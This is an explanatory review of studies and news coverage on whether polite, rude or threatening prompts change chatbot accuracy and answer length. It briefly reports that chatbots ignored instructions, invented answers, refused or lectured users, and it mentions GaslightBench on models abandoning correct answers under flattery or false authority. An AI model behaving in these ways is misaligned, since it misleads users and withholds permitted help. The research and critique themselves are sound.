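Dobariya and Kumar proposed that the models differed because tone affects how much reasoning a model does. The Gemini 2.5 models can generate hidden reasoning before they answer, up to a limit called a thinking budget. In their framework, a router assesses the prompt and selects a mode, such as a fast reply or deep thinking. A threat might push Gemini 2.5 Flash into deep thinking and improve its answers. GPT-5-nano might treat the same threat as an attempt to get around safety rules and spend its effort checking for violations.

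The researchers call these modes speculative and hard to verify in closed models. Their only direct evidence is an initial test in which Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% between tones, but longer answers would also take more time, even without a change of mode. The framework can also explain either result, since it can attribute a gain to deeper thinking and a loss to safety checks. To test it, researchers would need to measure the hidden reasoning for each tone and see whether the accuracy differences disappear when they hold that reasoning constant.

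They also point out that the Gemini 2.5 models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each word piece passes through only some parts of the network. This is also routing, but it works on individual word pieces and does not determine how long a model reasons. Tone could affect this routing without affecting the length of reasoning, or the reverse.

### Step-by-step answers

Kumar and Dobariya also set the Gemini models' thinking budget to zero in the July 2026 experiment with step-by-step answers and prefixes of similar length. They used only one new prefix for each tone, and the new threat was that the model's environment would be "wiped and permanently terminated".

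With the same four models and 570 MMLU questions, the accuracy spread fell from 11.1 points to 0.8 for GPT-5-nano, from 12.5 to 3.0 for Flash Lite and from 2.1 to 1.2 for GPT-4o. It rose from 1.3 to 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Written reasoning may have made the models less sensitive to tone, but the new prefixes could also explain the drop.

No model did best with the same tone from one experiment to the next. Neutral prompts went from best to worst for GPT-4o and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's reversal would follow from the routing conjecture if threats had helped by triggering hidden reasoning, which was off in the later experiment. GPT-4o's reversal needs another explanation, and the simplest is that a prefix's exact wording matters more than its tone.

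Flash Lite again gave the same answers in every run, so its results can be compared question by question. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that it got right with the neutral prefix and wrong with the rude one. The 3-point gap implies that it got about eight others wrong with the neutral prefix and right with the rude one. An exact test on that split gives p = 0.005. However, neutral and rude were the best and worst of seven tones, and a Bonferroni correction for all 21 pairs raises the p-value to about 0.1.

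In about 20 of the 25 cases, the model chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut in its reasoning. In one physics question, it used a standard formula, ignored the speed of a truck, and answered in 435 output tokens (the word pieces a model generates). With the neutral prefix, it worked through the full calculation in 10,358 tokens and answered correctly.

### Rudeness or brevity?

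Answer length varied far more than accuracy. Kumar and Dobariya report a difference in output tokens of up to 44.3%, which affects cost because companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. The 44.3% figure is for Flash Lite, which averaged 2,195 tokens with the polite prefix and 1,222 with the neutral one. It is the gap divided by the larger number, and it means that answers were 80% longer with the polite prefix than with the neutral one.

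The other three models gave their shortest answers after the rude prefix, but that prefix also told them not to "give any extra text". The neutral prefix asked for a single letter. The table lists the average number of output tokens beside the wording that could have shortened the answer.

| Tone | Wording that asks for a short or quick answer | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
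|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | none | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | none | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
| Polite | none | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | "Provide the single letter" | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | "Do not waste my time or give any extra text" | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
| Very rude | "without any useless commentary" | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
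| Threatening | "answer this instantly" | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |

In every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, each of the four prefixes that ask for a short or quick answer produced shorter answers than any of the three that don't. The neutral prefix, which isn't rude, produced the shortest answers in Flash Lite and nearly the shortest in GPT-5-nano. Brevity instructions therefore explain the pattern at least as well as rudeness does. The experiment didn't include a polite request to be brief, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

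Bennett (2026), in *Does Being Rude to AI Work?*, did separate them in a test of polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models, and much of the apparent saving from rude prompts disappeared. Bennett published the test in October 2026 on the blog of Arize, which sells software for evaluating AI systems and so benefits when developers test their prompts.

An earlier study of real requests found that politeness made answers slightly shorter. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, took 15,961 English prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote each prompt in the opposite tone (for example, "Write a critique" became "Could you please write a critique") and then answered both versions. After controlling for prompt length, answers to the non-polite versions were about 14 tokens longer, or roughly 3%. When 401 people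 rated a sample of the answers, their ratings showed no significant difference in quality.

This doesn't directly contradict the July results. "Non-polite" here included any prompt that GPT-4-Turbo did not classify as polite, and most of these were merely direct. The researchers also limited the difference in length between the two versions to five tokens, which left little room to add an instruction to be brief. For ordinary requests, leaving out "please" didn't save tokens with this model.

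### Newer models

*Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) includes the most recent models in any of these tests, but it covers a different task. Zhang and Li asked eight models to rate how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the ratings with human ones for up to 3,498 query-passage pairs. They used five levels of politeness, each with three wordings, and kept the rating instructions identical.

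Zhang and Li measured the models' agreement with human raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Compared with neutral wording, the rudest wording changed kappa by 0.001 for GPT-5.5, 0.011 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.023 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a clear pattern. Its kappa rose by about 0.05 at both extremes of politeness, apparently because it gave lower ratings there. It had been more lenient than the human raters, so lower ratings brought it closer to them without necessarily improving its judgment.

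Using three wordings per level also showed that the effect can depend on the particular wording. One very deferential prompt cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement from 0.45 to 0.27, while two others that a politeness classifier rated the same did not. If only that prompt had been tested, courtesy would have appeared to badly harm the model's performance.

Accuracy on easy tasks no longer reveals much about newer models. The newsletter article *Does it matter if you’re polite to Claude?* reports a small test of coding tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were correct every time in every tone, though rude prompts drew the shortest responses. Searches found no published test of how tone affects the leading models of December 2026, which are newer than any of these.

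## How the press reported the findings

### The 2024 study and the cost of "please"

Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that very rude prompts often lowered scores and that extra politeness did not reliably raise them. The second finding is easy to miss because "rudeness hurts" seems to imply "politeness helps". Searches found no news coverage of the study in 2024 and only one report in 2025, in a story about money.

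In April 2025, a Twitter user asked how much money OpenAI had lost because people are polite to its models. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, replied, "tens of millions of dollars well spent–you never know". He gave no calculation and was at least partly joking.

Bordoloi (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be Polite With AI?*, compared this figure with the 2024 study. The article, on the technology site Sify, opens with the claim that polite prompts "do squeeze better answers out of AI". Bordoloi later reports the second finding, that overly polite prompts made no difference, but this undercuts the opening. Bordoloi also compares the answers that impolite prompts get to the picture on a damaged phone screen. That comparison might fit Llama2-70B, whose score roughly halved, but GPT-4 scored slightly higher with the rudest English prompt than with the politest.

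Altman's view did not contradict the research, though Bordoloi asks why it did. Extra words can cost money whether or not they improve the answer, and Altman called the money well spent.

### Five reports on the 2025 paper

The 2025 paper by Dobariya and Kumar got more coverage. The trade site Virtualization Review published Ramel's *Rude Prompts Yield Smarter ChatGPT Answers, Study Finds* on October 28, 2025. Fortune published *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) two days later, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV rewrote that story as *Being Rude To ChatGPT May Make It Smarter*. The other two articles are *The Politeness Paradox*, on United Nations University's computing blog, and *Why being polite to AI might be hurting your results*, on the African technology site TechCabal.

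| Outlet | Claim in the headline | 50 questions? | Model tested | Preprint? | Warning against hostility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtualization Review (Ramel) | Rude prompts yield "smarter" answers | Yes | Only GPT-4o | Named the preprint site arXiv | No |
| Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | Being mean "can boost" accuracy | Yes | "Mostly" GPT-4o | Yes, and not peer-reviewed | Yes, also in the headline |
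| NDTV | Rudeness "may make it smarter" | No | GPT-4o | Yes, and not peer-reviewed | Yes |
| United Nations University | Rudeness brings "shockingly better results" | Yes | "Primarily" GPT-4o | No | Yes |
| TechCabal | Politeness "might be hurting your results" | Yes | GPT-4o | No | Yes, briefly |

The articles were mostly more careful than their headlines. Ramel gave the two scores, 80.8% and 84.8%, and the other four outlets gave the difference in percentage points. None of them confused percentage points with percent, a common mistake. The rise of 4 percentage points is about 5% in relative terms, so "5% more accurate" would have made it sound slightly larger.

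Fortune's word "mostly" comes from the paper. Dobariya and Kumar wrote that they had given the questions to GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and Claude. They mentioned initial results from o3 and Claude but published scores only for GPT-4o.

Ramel noted that ChatGPT 5 had already been out for a while, which is a useful caution because the study tested an older model. But Ramel also wrote that earlier research generally found better responses to polite prompts. That summary leaves out the second finding of the 2024 study, which TechCabal reported along with the first.

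NDTV reported "over 250 unique prompts," a phrase taken from Fortune, and did not mention the 50 questions behind them. There were exactly 250 prompts, five versions of each question. The omission matters because a reader who assumes there were 250 different questions would think a 4-point gap meant ten more correct answers, when it meant two.

NDTV also quotes Kumar as saying that "minor changes in how a question is asked can significantly affect the outcome". Fortune only paraphrased Kumar on this point, and NDTV cites no interview of its own, so NDTV probably turned the paraphrase into a quotation. Both outlets put the phrase "uncivil discourse" in quotation marks and link it to the researchers, but it isn't in the paper's October 2025 text. That text does contain the longer warning that Fortune quotes about user experience and harmful communication norms.

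That warning comes from a paragraph on ethics and is not one of the study's results. Fortune's original headline referred to "a new study exploring the consequences" of being mean, but Dobariya and Kumar measured only accuracy.

Kumar's conclusion was more modest than the headlines. In an email to Fortune, Kumar said that conversational interfaces have drawbacks and that "there is some value in APIs that are structured". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another in a fixed format. If small changes in wording alter the answers, a more structured way of asking could make them more consistent. An API alone would not be enough, because the requests can still contain ordinary sentences. The study's own script used an API to send its prompts, including those with insults.

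TechCabal wrote that the researchers presented the paper at a workshop of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and published it in September. This is unconfirmed, since the October text names no venue, and Ramel and Quiroz-Gutierrez both date the paper to October. The claim could still be true, because researchers often post preprints of workshop papers, but a workshop presentation would not strengthen the paper's evidence, which comes from 50 questions.

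### From "rude" to "direct"

Two of the outlets attributed the result to something other than rudeness itself. TechCabal suggested that rudeness might be a proxy for directness, and gave "Answer this" as an example of a rude prompt. The nearest prefix in the study is "If you're not completely clueless, answer this:", which includes an insult that TechCabal's example leaves out.

United Nations University attributed the gain from rude prompts to "brevity, clarity, and directness". It told readers they could get the same benefit without insults by giving short, precise instructions and cutting words such as "please".

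The study didn't test whether rude prompts scored higher because they were more direct. Its results count against that explanation, since the neutral prompts were short and direct but scored below the very rude ones. The rude prefixes weren't especially direct either. "I doubt you can even solve this" contains no instruction, while "Please answer the following question:" is a command with one polite word.

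The study says even less about cutting "please", because every prompt contained the word, even the rudest.

Dobariya and Kumar wrote that future work should look for ways to get the same gains without toxic phrasing. United Nations University presented this as something users could already do. Clear instructions may well be good advice for other reasons, but this experiment does not support that advice.

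The same article called the effect "real and replicable" within the study's scope, although it cited no replication. It described 50 questions as "solid for pattern detection" and counted 2,500 data points, though these were only repeated answers to the same questions. Dobariya and Kumar repeated the experiment in 2026 and did not find the steady rise again.

The article's list of limitations is better than most. It notes that ChatGPT's research feature wrote both the questions and the answer key, that the test was multiple-choice only, and that rudeness had worsened older models' performance in 2024. It also lists as an open question whether the effect would persist if the prompts were the same length, which the researchers addressed the following year.

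### From GPT-4o to "AI"

United Nations University and TechCabal both wrote headlines about "AI", and the United Nations University article concludes that newer systems "reward directness and brevity". The study tested only one model, so it cannot support a claim about newer systems in general.

The paper's wording encouraged reporters to generalize about LLMs. In the abstract, the researchers suggest that "newer LLMs may respond differently" to tone, and in the ethics section they state that "LLMs performed better" with rude phrasing. A reporter who relied on those passages would have repeated the researchers' overstatement. The researchers are more careful in the limitations section, where they warn that other models may behave differently.

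TechCabal also connected the result to GaslightBench, a December 2025 test of whether models abandon correct answers under flattery, emotional appeals or false claims of authority. This is a different problem, because a user who insists on a false statement adds misleading content, whereas the 2025 politeness study changed only how polite the wording was.

In the TechCabal article, Alex Tsado, founder of the community Alliance4AI, described a meeting with Anthropic staff in early December 2025. He said they told him they had noticed the effect and had added something to make their models react to nice or mean words. His second-hand account is unconfirmed, and it does not specify what Anthropic changed or whether the change affected accuracy.

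### Fortune's update

Fortune republished its story at least once with the same claims, then expanded it on November 22, 2026. The new headline still begins "Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy", but adds that tone could affect computing costs even more.

Some of the changes are improvements. In the new version, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that GPT-4o is no longer available to most users and describes the July 2026 cost study as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. But the account of later research moves from the 2025 experiment to the cost study without mentioning the repeat that Dobariya and Kumar had published in May. None of the other articles discussed here mentions the repeat either, though some came out before it.

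Fortune also reports that tone changed the amount of text a model generates by as much as 44.3%. The story doesn't explain that this is the gap between the polite and neutral prefixes for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so it doesn't measure any savings from rudeness.

Kumar told Fortune that rude, threatening language "expressing urgency" produces shorter responses, while polite and sycophantic requests produce longer ones. In Kumar and Dobariya's data, this holds for three of the four models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its longest answers on average after the threat. The mention of urgency matters because the hostile prefixes included instructions to be brief, which could account for the shorter answers.

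Kumar also said that their earlier work had found effects on accuracy of "a few percentage points". That fits the results for GPT-4o, but the May paper reported much larger spreads for GPT-5-nano and Flash Lite.

### The study of insults in real conversations

Two days before Fortune's update, TechRadar published the opposite view in *Stop swearing at ChatGPT* (2026), which said that rudeness "could be making its answers worse". The article was based on the company Searchable's analysis of real conversations, not on the experiments with multiple-choice questions.

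According to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal (2026), Searchable analyzed 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026 that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had voluntarily shared. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* reports the main results, that 33% of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words they sent were derogatory. People who choose to share their conversations may differ from other users, so the 33% may not hold for everyone.

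Press coverage linked the advice to be polite to the figures on complaints. 24 Kanal quoted Searchable staff as saying that 31% of complaints with swearing were resolved by the end of the conversation, compared with 41% of calm, clear corrections. The problem remained unfixed in 35% of cases with swearing and 24% without. These outcomes cover only about two thirds of each group, and 24 Kanal doesn't explain what happened in the rest or how Searchable judged that a problem was fixed.

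A Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, gives success rates of 24% with insults and 35% without. These look like the shares of problems left unfixed, mislabeled as success rates and swapped between the two groups. 24 Kanal's version is more credible because it includes all four numbers and attributes them to Searchable's staff.

Of the abusive messages, 52% came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. Many people were therefore swearing because the task was already going badly.

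Searchable found that 41% of calm complaints were resolved, compared with 31% of those with swearing. Differences in problem difficulty could produce this whole gap even if swearing had no effect. Suppose chatbots eventually fix 50% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, whatever the user's tone. If 70% of calm complaints concern easy problems, 41% will be resolved (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20). If people swear more when the problem is hard, so that only 37% of complaints with swearing concern easy ones, about 31% will be resolved.

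Searchable compared complaints with other complaints, which is fairer than comparing angry messages with all messages. But users complain after both first mistakes and fifth failed attempts, and they are more likely to swear after the fifth. Angry users may also give up sooner, leaving more problems unfixed when the conversation ends.

The comparison also mixes tone with information, because a calm, clear correction tells the model what to change and an insult alone doesn't. To isolate the effect of swearing, researchers could take conversations that had already gone wrong and continue each one twice with the same correction, adding profanity to only one version. The experiments on test questions don't show how swearing after a failed answer affects the model, because they put the insult before the first answer.

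Much of the coverage nevertheless treated the difference as an effect of rudeness. The summary of 24 Kanal's article claims that the research proved a direct negative effect on the correctness of answers, which Searchable had not measured. The Russian technology site CNews (2026) ran a headline saying that rude users only make things worse for themselves. CNews also wrote that more than a third of Americans are sometimes rude to chatbots, but the figure was 33% of Americans who use them. NEWStalk 870 told its audience that chatbots have feelings and perform worse when abused, but also passed on sensible advice to skip any preamble, polite or rude, and tell the chatbot exactly what went wrong.

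TechRadar's earlier headline was more careful. Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, attributed the one-in-three figure to a "new report" and made no claim about answer quality in the headline.

Other outlets connected the figure to Anthropic's new usage policy, which took effect on November 12. Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* (2026) warned in its headline that one in three Americans "could be in for a surprise". But the policy bans "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty, while Searchable's one-in-three figure includes people who swore at a chatbot once in a year. The ban does not address accuracy, so it is not evidence that politeness improves answers.
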